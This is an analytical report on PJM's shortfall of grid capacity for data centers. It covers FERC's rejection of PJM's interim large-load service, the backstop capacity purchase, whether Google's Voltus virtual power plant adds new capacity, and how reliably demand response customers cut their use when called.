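Suppose a region has 1,000 megawatts of reliable supply and a peak demand of 990. A new data center adds 50 megawatts, which leaves the region 40 megawatts short on the hottest afternoon. If the grid operator cuts everyone in proportion to their use, the data center loses about 2 megawatts and the other customers lose 38, although they had enough power before it arrived. If the operator cuts the data center first, it loses all 40. If the data center's owner brings 40 megawatts of new supply, nobody loses power.

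PJM's board wanted to protect other customers. PJM's fact sheet, *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), describes the plan as a way to connect data centers without exposing households and existing businesses to outages in severe heat or cold.

The White House and the region's governors have focused more on cost. In January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states issued a joint statement of principles calling for market rules that would strengthen reliability and lower electricity costs, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). They also suggested that data centers without their own power should pay for any emergency purchase of capacity, as ThinkSet's *Who Pays to Power AI Data Centers?* (2026) explains.

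In March, the White House followed with the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation their data centers need and to pay its full cost. By August, 38 data center companies had signed, including Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The pledge's wording fits the Voltus deal poorly because it refers to power from "new or otherwise additive power plants". In October, the Department of Energy used a broader term, saying large loads should be able to build, bring or buy *capacity*, which demand response can provide.

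The market monitor would go further than PJM. It argued in a complaint to FERC that PJM should have the authority to turn away large loads it cannot serve reliably. According to NYSRC (2026), New York's reliability council, the monitor wanted PJM's tariff to make clear that reliable service requires enough capacity as well as enough transmission. In the example above, the data center would have to wait until someone found the missing 40 megawatts.

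FERC denied the complaint on March 23. It found that reliability standards require PJM to calculate how much capacity the region needs and to identify a shortfall, but not to fix one, RTO Insider reported. FERC called the complaint procedurally inadequate but said the monitor had raised "very important issues". The decision left PJM free to connect data centers to a grid it expects to be short of capacity, which made it more urgent to decide who loses power first.

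### How PJM's plan would have worked

PJM called its plan Interim Resource Adequacy Service, having earlier named it "Connect and Manage". Under the outline its board published in July, large loads could connect without new capacity but had to cut their use or switch to backup power in limited circumstances (PJM, 2026). The details below come mainly from PJM's August 13 filing to FERC (PJM, 2026).

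The plan covered loads of at least 50 megawatts that started operating after June 1, 2027. It also covered growth at smaller sites. For example, if a 40-megawatt factory site added a 60-megawatt data center, the 60 megawatts would count. PJM left out areas where utilities supply their own capacity outside the auction.

If a 200-megawatt data center opened in Pennsylvania in 2028 and brought 120 megawatts of new accredited capacity, the remaining 80 megawatts would be exposed to cuts unless PJM's separate backstop purchase covered them. Those cuts could happen only in delivery years when data centers without new capacity left the region short of its reliability requirement.

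On a hot afternoon in such a year, PJM's operators might find they could not keep enough reserves. They would tell each local utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would have its uncovered data centers reduce their use under state-approved arrangements. The Pennsylvania data center would have to cut its grid use by up to 80 megawatts. It could keep its chips running if it had backup generators, so the rule was less severe than "cut off first" suggests. PJM also proposed to pay for the reductions, with utilities passing on the money.

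PJM planned to make these cuts before it called on ordinary demand response. That would have answered much of the complaint that homes and factories give up comfort or production for data centers. A family with a smart thermostat would have had to respond only if cuts to the uncovered data centers were not enough.

The plan would also have changed the capacity auction. From the 2029/30 delivery year, PJM would have left the uncovered 80 megawatts out of its demand curve and stopped buying capacity for them. Removing 6,831 megawatts of data centers from the demand used in the latest auction would have eliminated the shortfall on paper. The data centers would still have needed the power, but other customers would no longer have competed with them for scarce capacity.

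PJM intended the early cuts to be temporary for some data centers. If the region met certain conditions for three delivery years in a row, the starting date would move later, releasing data centers that had already connected. This explains the word "interim", but the region was so far below its reserve target that meeting those conditions could have taken a long time.

### Whether a virtual power plant would have qualified

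PJM used the term "Bring Your Own New Capacity", which is very close to the name of Voltus's product, for the supply a company could bring. It defined this as new megawatts of *unforced capacity*, the formal term for accredited capacity. The definition does not mention power plants, and demand response earns accredited capacity every year, so the definition alone would not have excluded a virtual power plant.

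But Voltus would also have had to meet PJM's proposed criteria, which were meant to encourage new capacity, and it is uncertain how they would have applied to customers who already owned their equipment. A thermostat enrolled in a program for the first time in 2027 would be new to the capacity market, but the air conditioner it controls might be 15 years old. A battery installed because of Google's contract would have a stronger claim to being new capacity.

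The capacity also had to clear a PJM auction before it could protect a data center. Voltus plans to deliver its capacity directly to a load-serving entity, so it might have had to change the arrangement or sell the megawatts through the auction first. Auction timing would also have mattered, because companies had to report their arrangements early enough for PJM to include them in its calculations.

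PJM proposed to fix the accredited value of the new capacity in the first delivery year of an arrangement, so a later fall in the rating would apparently not have reduced the data center demand it covered. This would have suited Google very well because it would have removed part of the accreditation risk from a contract that runs through 2040, at least for the purpose of avoiding cuts.

### The objections

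The states, utilities and data center companies had different reasons to dislike the plan. States regulate retail electricity service, including who gets it and on what terms. A governor may want data centers to bring new power plants but not want PJM to decide which customers in the state lose power.

Utilities would have had to carry out PJM's orders, agree on procedures with state regulators and handle the payments. If a data center refused to cut its power use, its local utility would have had to deal with the refusal on the day of the emergency.

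The main difficulty for a data center company is that a new power plant can take much longer to bring online than a data center takes to build. Power Magazine reported that the first group of applications under PJM's revised queue contains 715 projects totaling 201.5 gigawatts. A data center developer could sign a contract with one of those projects in 2027 and still face cuts to its power until the plant was running. Virtual power plants do not need a place in the queue, so this delay would have made them more valuable if PJM accepted them.

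Private contracts might also make a mandate unnecessary. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, cites Google's October contract with Constellation, which will pay for upgrades at 11 nuclear reactors. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion to add 890 megawatts. That is about $4.8 million per megawatt, or about 41 years of capacity payments at the capped auction price, so Gayed concludes that private contracts can finance new supply where the auction cannot.

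The comparison makes the auction look worse than it is, because a nuclear plant earns most of its money from selling energy. Gayed is right that Google signed without a mandate, but Google is one of the richest companies in the world and has made public promises about its electricity use. A competitor can connect a data center without buying new supply and rely on the reserves that everyone pays for. If Google pays for 1,170 megawatts and its competitors add the same amount of demand without new supply, the region's shortage does not shrink. The best argument for a rule is that a voluntary system does not require those competitors to add supply.

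### What FERC rejected and what it kept

On October 9, FERC rejected the interim service, the rules on bringing new capacity and the change to the auction's demand curve. Its main objection was legal. Data centers are mostly retail customers, and FERC wrote that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", as quoted by Gayed. PJM had tried to avoid this problem by placing the formal obligation on load-serving entities and leaving the details of the cuts to utilities and states, but FERC thought the plan still applied directly to the data centers.

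Ordinary demand response is voluntary, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that FERC could regulate payments for it. Under PJM's plan, a data center that brought no capacity could have had its power cut whether or not it wanted the payment. That would have interfered much more with a state's control of retail service.

FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Two identical 100-megawatt data centers, one opened in May 2027 and the other in July 2027, would place the same strain on the grid during a heat wave in 2029, but only the second would face early cuts. PJM had argued that new large loads form a separate class because they add to an existing shortage and can avoid the cuts by bringing capacity. That is a reasonable argument for charging newcomers for what they add, but a less convincing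 one for treating the two data centers differently in an emergency.

FERC kept two parts of PJM's plan, the 50-megawatt definition of a large load and a registry of such loads, which took effect on October 12. PJM may file a revised plan. For now, the decision leaves the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

FERC's objections concerned who can impose the obligation and whether PJM had fairly defined which customers it covers. FERC did not decide that data centers should be free to rely on other people's capacity. But in practice, PJM's ordinary demand response customers, including those Voltus enrolls, will still be asked to cut their power use before data centers that have brought no new supply.

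PJM also still counts those data centers in its auction demand. Removing them before the next auction, as state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor want, would achieve one of the rejected plan's aims.

### The backstop purchase

PJM also proposed buying the missing capacity itself. On July 31, it asked FERC to approve a one-time "reliability backstop" to cover the 6,831-megawatt shortfall for 2028/29, minus any new capacity that data centers brought. Sellers would get longer contracts than in the ordinary auction, which should make new plants easier to finance.

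PJM wanted approval by September 29 so it could take offers from September 30 to October 21. FERC approved only part of the plan on September 29. Gayed reports that FERC accepted the basic design, including a cap of $555 per megawatt-day on the average price, but suspended the purchase until February 28, 2027, and opened a written proceeding on who should pay. PJM then postponed the purchase.

The limit is 71 percent above the latest auction price and almost the same as the $554.72 price in a simulation of that auction without a cap. PJM would in effect pay the uncapped price for the additional capacity but not for capacity from existing plants. The table shows the most the purchase could cost each year at its original size and at the size Jefferies analysts thought possible in November.

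| Size of purchase | Maximum annual cost | Per person in PJM |
|---|---|---|
| 6,831 MW | $1.38 billion | $20.65 |
| 630 MW | $128 million | $1.90 |

If PJM spread the cost of even the larger purchase over everyone, each person's costs would rise only modestly. If PJM instead charged it to data centers that lacked their own capacity, a 100-megawatt data center could owe up to $20.3 million a year. The Department of Energy and the governors favor something like the second approach.

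The harder problem is who pays if the data center is never built. If PJM signs long-term contracts for 500 megawatts because a developer plans a large campus in Ohio, and the developer cancels, the capacity could still cost up to $101 million a year. ThinkSet warns that the remaining customers would probably have to pay. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy, in a filing at FERC, proposed tracking whether each project opens, shrinks or is canceled, to help "assign costs for new generation to the customers responsible". Tracking helps only if the developer has already agreed to pay, because a company that has canceled its project may have no electricity account to charge.

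ThinkSet also identifies a risk that backstop capacity could later enter the ordinary auction, lower the price and push older plants to close. The region would then have paid extra for new supply while losing some of its existing supply.

These risks became much smaller when utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads. The consultancy ICF concluded that PJM's revised plan reduces the risks for utilities, Howland reported on November 3. The revised plan would also make Google's contract look larger, because the virtual power plant would be nearly twice the size of a 630-megawatt backstop if PJM credited all 1,170 megawatts. However, a smaller purchase is safer only if the new forecasts are right. If the data centers dropped from the forecasts are built after all, PJM will have bought too little and have less time to fix the problem.

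### The November filings

The rejected plan was one of several attempts to deal with large loads. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to show that their rules for connecting large loads were fair or to propose better ones. The orders apply to loads above 50 megawatts that connect to lines of more than 69 kilovolts, according to the law firm White & Case. They followed a directive from the energy secretary in October 2025 (FERC, 2026).

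The operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM focused on speed, proposing to study new loads and new generation together in a one-year review. Other operators' proposals included flexible demand, bring-your-own-capacity rules and more transparent costs, Howland reported. A joint review could help a company that brings a power plant along with its data center. It offers less to a company that brings a virtual power plant, because its resources are already spread across existing connections.

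PJM could also try again with an optional service. In its August filing, it compared its plan to one at the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States. There, a large load can connect sooner if it accepts interruptions until enough supply or transmission is ready. A data center that chose such a service to connect sooner would have less reason to complain about discrimination, though states might still object to PJM's role.

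FERC may eventually write its own rules. Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that FERC would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to deal with its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). A federal rule that cuts power to retail customers would face the same limits that FERC applied to PJM. FERC has more room to change what load-serving entities must buy in the wholesale market or how PJM divides the cost.

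### What Google's contract can achieve without a federal rule

Because PJM's plan was rejected, Google's contract does not give its data centers protected status in a shortage. The contract's regulatory value depends on what utilities and states will offer in return. Google has not announced a connection agreement or special rate that relies on the Voltus capacity, so the following uses are possibilities.

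The most direct use is in talks about a new data center. Imagine a utility in PJM that can supply 200 megawatts of a proposed 300-megawatt site but lacks capacity for the rest. A state regulator could approve a tariff with these terms:

- The data center can use all 300 megawatts if Google delivers 100 megawatts of accredited capacity each year.
- If Google delivers less, the data center must cut its own use by the difference when the grid is short.

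If Voltus enrolls customers who can cut 110 megawatts and PJM's rating falls from 91 to 80 percent, the capacity drops from about 100 megawatts to 88, and the data center has to be ready to cut the other 12. PJM tried to impose this choice on data centers, but here the state sets the terms for its own retail customer. PJM has said it expects to help develop model tariffs for state commissions, so versions of the idea could spread without FERC's approval.

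The same tariff would give critics some of what they want, because Google would have to use its own flexibility whenever its purchased capacity fell short. It would also give the utility a reason to check that the capacity existed.

Such a bargain is easiest where one utility both connects the data center and supplies its power. In states where customers can choose a retailer, the retailer may be the load-serving entity that receives Voltus's capacity, while a separate utility decides when to connect the site. That utility gains little from the retailer's lower capacity costs. Google would have to persuade the state regulator to link the two, or offer the utility something else, such as demand reductions that relieve its crowded lines.

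The registry could make these bargains easier to enforce. In its July outline, PJM meant the registry to help states judge whether new large loads were bringing their own supply, according to the American Public Power Association. If the surviving registry still collects that information, a Virginia regulator could see which data centers Google has matched with Voltus capacity, and Google could not easily use the same megawatts to support applications in both Virginia and Ohio.

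Google could also use the contract to avoid backstop charges, if PJM exempts data centers that have their own capacity. At the original size of the backstop purchase, the charge could be up to $202,575 a year for each uncovered megawatt. Covering 1,170 megawatts would save Google up to $237 million a year, well above the roughly $139 million that the capacity would cost at the latest auction price. With the smaller purchase, if data centers with 6,300 megawatts of uncovered demand shared the cost of a 630-megawatt backstop, the charge would be about $20,000 per megawatt a year. Google would save only about $24 million a year, so the contract would need other benefits, such as an earlier connection, to justify its cost.

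The deal may also have begun as preparation for PJM's rule. Google and Voltus were presumably negotiating in the two months before the October announcement, and FERC was still considering the rule for most of that time. Google went ahead after the rejection, which showed that it either values the capacity for other reasons or expects a similar obligation to return.

Buying early could backfire because PJM's plan gave credit only for new capacity, and a later rule would need its own cutoff date for what counts as new. If that date were 2029, customers Voltus enrolled in 2027 might count as existing capacity, and Google would have to buy more to cover the same data centers. Google could reduce this risk by asking states to recognize the capacity now, in tariffs that last as long as the contract.

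## Whether the gigawatt is new capacity

Customers who enroll with Voltus add to PJM's supply only if their reductions in electricity use would not have been available anyway. Google wrote in June that its first agreement "enables new capacity for the system." In October, Guernsey told Canary Media that the gigawatt is in addition to what Voltus already bids into PJM's capacity market.

Guernsey compares the deal with Voltus's own sales. A factory that switches to Voltus from a rival aggregator adds capacity to Voltus's total but not to PJM's, so her claim could be true even if part of the gigawatt already existed. Voltus could also bid less capacity into the next auction, move the customers it left out to Google's virtual power plant, and still describe the gigawatt as additional to its remaining bids.

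### What makes capacity additional

Capacity is additional if the reduction would not have been available without Google's money:

Additional capacity = reductions available with the contract − reductions available without it

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the contract, so the calculation depends on a judgment about each customer. There are four main cases:

- **A customer new to demand response.** A bakery that has never sold a reduction signs up because Voltus offers it payments through 2040. Its whole reduction is additional.
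- **A customer from another program or aggregator.** A factory already sells a 1-megawatt cut through a rival and switches to Voltus for better pay. PJM gains nothing unless the factory promises a larger cut.
- **A customer who would have enrolled anyway.** A warehouse owner learns that a megawatt now earns more than $100,000 a year before the aggregator's share and is ready to sign with any aggregator. Google's contract changes who pays the owner but adds no capacity.
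- **A newly installed battery.** Its capacity is additional if the owner would not have bought it without the contract. If the site already sold a 1-megawatt cut and the battery raises that to 1.5, only the extra half megawatt counts.

The age of the equipment is a poor guide to whether its capacity is new. Touriño Jacobo reported that Sunrun will supply Voltus from a portion of its home solar and battery systems. A family that bought one of these batteries for blackouts may leave it fully charged through a heat wave. Enrolling it would give the grid a reduction in demand it did not have before, even without new equipment. If the battery was already in a utility's program, the grid might gain nothing.

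### A worked example

If Voltus signs up 1,000 megawatts for Google, but 300 would have enrolled anyway and 100 moved from a rival, then 600 are new. These figures are hypothetical, as is the split of the 600 between batteries and other customers.

| Source of the capacity | Contracted MW | Additional MW |
|---|---|---|
| Customers new to demand response | 450 | 450 |
| New batteries that depended on the contract | 150 | 150 |
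| Customers who would have enrolled anyway | 300 | 0 |
| Customers who moved from a rival | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

If Google paid the latest auction price of $325 per megawatt-day for all 1,000 megawatts, each additional megawatt would cost about $542 a day, just under the $555 limit on PJM's backstop purchase.

The missing 400 megawatts matter most if Google uses the contract to get data centers connected sooner. If those data centers needed 1,000 megawatts of capacity, the region would have 400 megawatts less spare capacity than with neither the contract nor the data centers.

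The total gain could be larger if the rival had already sold its 100 megawatts in an auction. The rival would then have to replace the lost customers or pay a penalty, and if it recruited new ones, the gain would rise to 700 megawatts.

The number of additional megawatts can also change over time. If the auction price fell back to its 2024/25 level, a megawatt of demand response would earn only about $9,600 a year at the current rating, and some of the customers behind the 300 megawatts that would have enrolled anyway would probably leave. A contract through 2040 could keep them, so their capacity might count as additional in 2034 even though it didn't in 2028. But some customers who need Google's money to join in 2028 would have joined by 2032 without it, so their capacity would stop counting as additional.

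Keeping existing customers is valuable when capacity is short. Smith (2026), in *Demand Response Should be a Priority in PJM’s Large Load Approach*, warned PJM against inadvertently forcing existing supply out of the market. He runs CPower, a rival aggregator, and has an obvious interest in protecting its existing customers. Still, a new customer adds no net capacity if an existing one quits.

### Why PJM's registration rules do not settle the question

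PJM's rules make it hard to sell the same reduction twice. The account number on each registration helps PJM detect when two aggregators try to register the same site. If a customer in both load management and economic demand response gets overlapping calls, load management rules apply, according to Baker. So a factory that sells a 1-megawatt cut as capacity and also offers it in the energy market is still a 1-megawatt resource.

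PJM also removes the overlap from its totals. The two programs had a combined 11,837 megawatts in 2025/26, but McAnany counted 9,778 after adjusting for customers in both.

A reduction could also count twice if PJM both treated it as supply and let it lower the demand forecast. If customers cut 1,000 megawatts on the hottest day of the year and PJM based its next forecast on metered demand, it would plan for 1,000 megawatts less and then count the same customers toward that smaller requirement. PJM avoids this by adding the cuts back to its record of demand, as it did with about 5,400 megawatts for July 2, 2026.

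None of this proves that the capacity is new. When a factory switches to Voltus from a competitor, PJM ends one registration and accepts another. Its records correctly count the factory once, but the region has no more capacity than before. The records also don't show whether a warehouse joined because of Google's contract or would have joined anyway.

### Where the capacity goes

The effect on PJM's auction depends on how Voltus and Google use the capacity. In the next table, PJM would be 6,800 megawatts short without the contract. Its supply already includes the 400 non-additional megawatts from the worked example, and PJM credits every contracted megawatt in full.

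| Use of the 1,000 MW | Change in auction supply | Change in auction demand | Measured shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | – | – | 6,800 MW |
| Voltus sells it in the auction | +600 MW | none | 6,200 MW |
| A utility uses it to meet its obligation | −400 MW | −1,000 MW | 6,200 MW |
| Google or a utility keeps it outside the market | −400 MW | none | 7,200 MW |

If Voltus sold the capacity in the auction, load-serving entities would pay for it, and Google might only have to top up the price or guarantee it for longer. With PJM this short of capacity, the extra 600 megawatts would not displace a power plant. In a year with plenty of supply, they could lower the auction price and cause an old plant to close, which would undo part of the gain.

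The third row is closest to Latitude Media's description of the contract, in which Voltus delivers capacity directly to the load-serving entity. The utility needs to buy 1,000 megawatts less in the auction, but 400 megawatts that other buyers could have used are no longer for sale there. The shortfall therefore shrinks by 600 megawatts, the same as in an auction sale.

If capacity were kept outside the market, perhaps to satisfy a state regulator, PJM's measured shortage would get worse even though customers could cut their use by 600 megawatts more than before. PJM might then buy capacity the region did not need, and other customers would pay for it. This seems unlikely for the first 100 megawatts, because Voltus promised accredited capacity.

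PJM has already held its main auctions for delivery years through May 2029, so capacity that starts in 2027 will need a private arrangement or one of PJM's smaller follow-up auctions.

### How much untapped demand response PJM has

Recent enrollment suggests that many customers will join without Google's money. *2025 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report* (McAnany, 2025) lists 16,355 locations with 7,414 megawatts in load management for 2024/25. A year later there were 20,883 locations with 8,821 megawatts. The increase of 1,407 megawatts exceeds Google's entire purchase, and it came as the auction price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day.

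Some of that growth was probably not new capacity either. Capacity enrolled only in the economic program fell by 157 megawatts over the same year. If those customers added a capacity commitment instead of leaving, they account for about a tenth of the growth in load management.

The growth also varied widely by area. In FirstEnergy's ATSI zone, mainly in northern Ohio, load management grew by 541 megawatts although the number of locations rose by only 41. Most of this probably came from a few very large sites or from larger commitments by existing customers. In the ComEd zone in Illinois, 1,764 more locations added only 204 megawatts, or about 116 kilowatts each. At that size, Google's 1,170 megawatts would take about 10,000 sites, so the number of customers Voltus must recruit depends heavily on whether it can attract large factories.

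Aggregators offered slightly less demand response in the auction for 2028/29 than for 2025/26, even though the price was higher. If many more customers were ready to enroll at $325, aggregators should have offered more. This makes it less likely that most of Google's gigawatt would have been enrolled without the deal.

But there are other explanations. The round-the-clock commitment that begins in June 2027 excludes some customers, and aggregators may have held back capacity for private buyers. Voltus signed its first agreement with Google the month before the July 2026 auction. If it kept customers out of that auction to sell their reductions to Google, part of the gigawatt would otherwise have been offered there. Neither company has published the figures needed to check this.

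Households are a large potential source of capacity. PJM's 67 million people live in roughly 27 million households. If one in ten enrolled a thermostat that saved a kilowatt, they would provide 2,700 megawatts in summer, more than twice Google's purchase. Most of that would be unavailable in winter, and aggregators would have to persuade 2.7 million households to enroll.

Aggregators have also had trouble getting household meter data, which utilities blame on state privacy rules. In July 2026, FERC told PJM to accept statistical samples when detailed data is not reasonably available, Canary Media reported. PJM staff and the market monitor had opposed the change. The new rule should help Voltus enroll homes for Google, but it helps other aggregators too, so more of those homes might have enrolled without the Google deal.

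Sunrun, Tesla and Renew Home hope to offer 16 gigawatts, about twice the demand response in the latest auction, which suggests that sellers see plenty of room for growth. But that figure is a sales target, and customers may not accept that much. Some Sunrun batteries could serve either that plan or Voltus's contract, and PJM can count each reduction only once.

Monitoring Analytics thinks PJM overrates demand response as capacity. It also objects to how PJM measures demand response, which bears on whether the gigawatt is new. Because PJM relies on customers' past peak demand, a factory that has since shut a production line could add to the capacity PJM counts and earn money from Google without cutting its power use when PJM calls for reductions.

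Batteries installed after the deal are the part of the gigawatt most likely to be capacity that would not otherwise have been built, because developers can borrow against a long contract in a way they can't against one-year auction prices. The larger these batteries' share of the gigawatt, the more of it is likely to be new.

### The gigawatt beside demand growth

The next table compares the deal with the demand it is meant to help serve and with the existing market. The last column applies the 60 percent from the worked example to all 1,170 megawatts.

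| Compared with | Size | All 1,170 MW | If 702 MW are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's forecast peak for summer 2026 | 156,400 MW | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| PJM's forecast of new large loads by the early 2030s | 30,000–34,000 MW | 3.4–3.9% | 2.1–2.3% |
| PJM load management in 2025/26 | 8,821 MW | 13% | 8% |
| Virtual power plants in North America | 37,500 MW | 3.1% | 1.9% |

WDAD Radio (2026) reported the 2026 peak forecast and the 7,800 megawatts of demand response that PJM had under contract for the summer. PJM forecasts a peak of 222 gigawatts in 2036, which implies average growth of about 6.6 gigawatts a year. Google's purchase would offset about two months of that growth, or a little over one month if only 702 megawatts are new.

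The deal is much larger relative to its own industry. Wood Mackenzie's continent-wide count of 37.5 gigawatts, cited by Heatmap News, was up 13.7 percent, or about 4.5 gigawatts, from the year before. Google's contract equals about a quarter of that increase.

Even if virtual power plants grew rapidly from this base, power plants and large batteries would have to meet most new demand. In a January 2025 report, the Department of Energy estimated that the United States had about 30 gigawatts of enrolled virtual power plant capacity and expected 200 gigawatts of new peak demand by 2030, according to S&P Global (2025). Doubling that capacity would cover only 15 percent of the new demand.

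### What disclosures would settle the question

PJM could identify customers who moved from other aggregators by comparing the account numbers in Google's virtual power plant with earlier registrations. It would not have to name anyone. It would only need to report the yearly total of megawatts from sites with no registration in the previous three years, along with any increase at sites that were already registered. Utilities would need to do the same for their own programs, which PJM's records may not cover.

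Voltus could publish how much capacity it offers in each PJM auction, excluding Google's. If those offers fell by 400 megawatts while Google's virtual power plant grew by 1,000, Voltus would have added at most a net 600 megawatts. The two companies could also name the load-serving entities that receive the capacity and say whether Voltus sells any of it in the auction.

To judge whether a battery is new capacity, it helps to know when the owner ordered it and whether the lender relied on the Google contract. The contract gives other customers little new reason to enroll if Google pays no more than the auction price and they can leave each year without a penalty.

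Customers who would have enrolled anyway are harder to identify, but the oversubscribed first phase offers a way to estimate their share of the capacity. Suppose customers with 150 megawatts applied for the first 100 megawatts, and Voltus chose among them at random. If 20 of the 50 megawatts left out then joined ordinary demand response, about 40 percent of the accepted capacity would probably have joined without the deal. The estimate would be less reliable if Voltus picked the best sites first, or if the customers left out were waiting for a place in the larger deal.

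## Whether enrolled customers cut their use when called

Google's virtual power plant will not start operating until 2027, so the closest evidence comes from PJM's existing demand response customers. In the summer of 2025, they delivered about two-thirds of the reductions they had committed to.

### The main calls since 2022

The table gives PJM's score for each call, which is based on customers' past peak demand. Where available, it also gives the market monitor's score, which is based on customers' estimated normal use. Commitments are in megawatts before accreditation and cover only the customers PJM called. The 2022 figures come from PJM's *Load Management Report 2022/2023* (2023). For 2025, PJM's results come from Langbein's *Load Management Event Performance (Summer 2025) and Associated Next Steps* (2025), and the market monitor's scores come from Monitoring Analytics' *Summer 2025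 Demand Response Performance* (2025).

| Date | Area called | Hours | Committed, MW | Credited, MW | PJM's score | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 23, 2022 | All of PJM | 4 | 4,252 | 5,074 | 119% | – |
| Dec. 24, 2022 | All of PJM | 19 | 7,439 | 9,678 | 130% | – |
| June 23, 2025 | Mid-Atlantic, Virginia | 7 | 1,387 | 876 | 63% | 69% |
| June 24, 2025 | All of PJM | 7 | 4,053 | 2,936 | 72% | 71% |
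| June 25, 2025 | Mid-Atlantic, Virginia, Allegheny | 4 | 1,687 | 1,041 | 62% | 69% |
| July 28, 2025 | Baltimore, Washington, Virginia | 5 | 571 | 386 | 68% | 72% |
| July 29, 2025 | All of PJM | 6 | 4,038 | 2,607 | 65% | 70% |
| Aug. 11, 2025 | Baltimore | 10 | 226 | 120 | 53% | – |
| Jan. 25, 2026 | Baltimore, Washington, Virginia | 4.5 | – | – | about 100% | 50–58% |

PJM's region-wide calls in 2025 went only to customers who get one or two hours' notice. Customers on 30 minutes' notice make up more than half of load management, according to PJM's *Load Management Report 2024/2025* (2025), but in summer 2025 PJM called them only in Baltimore on August 11. That call had the lowest score of the summer, although these customers can shut down faster and might be more dependable.

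Aggregators like Voltus did worse than the overall totals. Over the six days, they delivered 61 percent of their commitments, while utilities running their own programs delivered 112 percent. Langbein did not break the results down by aggregator, so Voltus may have done better or worse than 61 percent. According to S&P Global, Voltus's rival CPower announced that its customers across the country had delivered 38 gigawatt-hours of relief from January through September 2025, but that total does not show how much they had promised.

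During the heat wave of July 2026, PJM called customers across the region for up to eight hours on July 2 and nine on July 3, according to PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026). Baker put the cuts at about 6,113 megawatts on the first day and 5,037 on the second. These figures are what aggregators told PJM to expect, although S&P Global reported them as preliminary performance. Aggregators' forecasts were too high in 2025, when the monitor found that customers delivered 70 percent of the expected cut in June and July. At that rate, the July 2 call would have reduced demand by about 4,280 megawatts.

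### Winter calls

The two scores are close for summer 2025 but far apart for winter. Utility Dive reported that 24 percent of PJM's generating capacity was unexpectedly offline at the peak of Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. PJM called on demand response for 23 hours over two days, and by PJM's measure customers cut their use by much more than they had promised.

Aggregators had told PJM to expect cuts averaging 4,376 megawatts on December 23 and 7,323 megawatts on December 24. They later claimed energy payments for cuts averaging 945 megawatts on the first day and 2,158 megawatts on the second, or 22 and 29 percent of those forecasts. The true cuts may have been somewhat larger, because not every customer can claim an energy payment.

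PJM's operators got less than a third of the relief they expected from the calls, which came on a Friday evening and on Christmas Eve, when many workplaces were probably closed or winding down. O'Neill explained for PJM in *Load Management and PRD Performance* (2023) that a customer can meet its commitment by postponing power use as well as by reducing it. A factory that delays its evening shift helps because starting the shift would have made the shortage worse, but one that had already closed for Christmas adds no relief.

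Under PJM's rules, this counted as a success. Aggregators collected about $78 million in bonuses for load management during the storm and paid $1.4 million in penalties, while power plants faced about $1.8 billion in charges. Voltus (2023) announced that its PJM customers had performed at 116 percent. If Voltus used PJM's measure, its figure was below the storm average of 126 percent and does not measure how far customers' use actually fell.

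PJM called on customers on Sunday, January 25, 2026, during another severe cold spell. It sent the first notice at 12:30 p.m. for cuts starting at 2:30 (PJM, 2026). Monitoring Analytics put customers' performance at about 50 percent in one place and 58 percent in another, and nobody paid a penalty for falling short. After speaking with aggregators, it concluded that some customers had chosen not to respond and that many seemed unable to respond in extreme cold. An apartment building with electric heating, for instance, needs the most power on the winter days when PJM is most likely to call for cuts.

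Power plants also fail in the cold. Equipment problems took as much as 18,000 megawatts of generation out of service during the same storm, according to Romero Luna (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern*. That equals about 14 percent of the average output of PJM's plants over those ten days, a serious loss but much smaller than the share of demand response that was missing.

### Why tests look better than real calls

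PJM's *Load Management and PRD Event Performance* (2025) reports that customers scored 103 percent in tests for 2024/25 but 67 percent in real calls the following summer. Customers also scored higher in tests than in real calls in 2013/14 (129 versus 94 percent) and 2019/20 (150 versus 78 percent).

Until 2023, aggregators chose when to hold their own tests. PJM now schedules them, but a week before a two-week testing window opens, it announces which areas it will test, and it names the day one day ahead. *Load Management and PRD Event Performance Education* (Langbein, 2025) illustrates how an aggregator can use that time to check that a generator starts and to schedule maintenance in areas that PJM is not testing. A factory can move its workers to another job and make sure the person who shuts down the furnace is on site. PJM usually gives a day's warning of a possible real call too, but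 the customer does not know whether the call will come.

A test also lasts only two hours, while the summer calls in the table lasted four to ten hours. A four-hour battery can run at full power for the whole test but not for an eight-hour call.

Retests raise the scores further. An aggregator that achieves more than 75 percent in an area can retest the failed sites as often as it likes and choose which retest counts. Suppose a site succeeds on 70 percent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent:

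Chance of passing with one retest = 1 − 0.3² = 91%

Chance of passing with three retests = 1 − 0.3⁴ = 99%

The tests do catch some failures. In 2024/25, aggregators paid about $18 million for a combined shortfall of 835 megawatts, although surpluses elsewhere brought the overall score above 100 percent.

Even in a real call, PJM can miss a site's failure because it averages the site's hourly results. A site that promised a 1-megawatt cut could deliver 1.5 megawatts for the first four hours of a six-hour call and nothing for the last two, perhaps because its battery ran out, and still score 100 percent. Monitoring Analytics' *DR Penalties* (2026) recommends scoring each hour separately.

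For the 2027/28 auction, PJM planned to limit what aggregators could offer if they had delivered less than 85 percent in summer 2025, unless they showed why their customers would do better. New controls or stricter contracts could count as evidence. In Langbein's example, an aggregator with 300 megawatts of existing customers could offer only 263.5 megawatts.

### Whether it pays to respond

PJM's customers faced no penalties for ignoring the 2025 calls, but they could earn energy payments for responding. According to Monitoring Analytics, the payments came to about $58 million for the five days in June and July, or roughly $1,100 per megawatt-hour.

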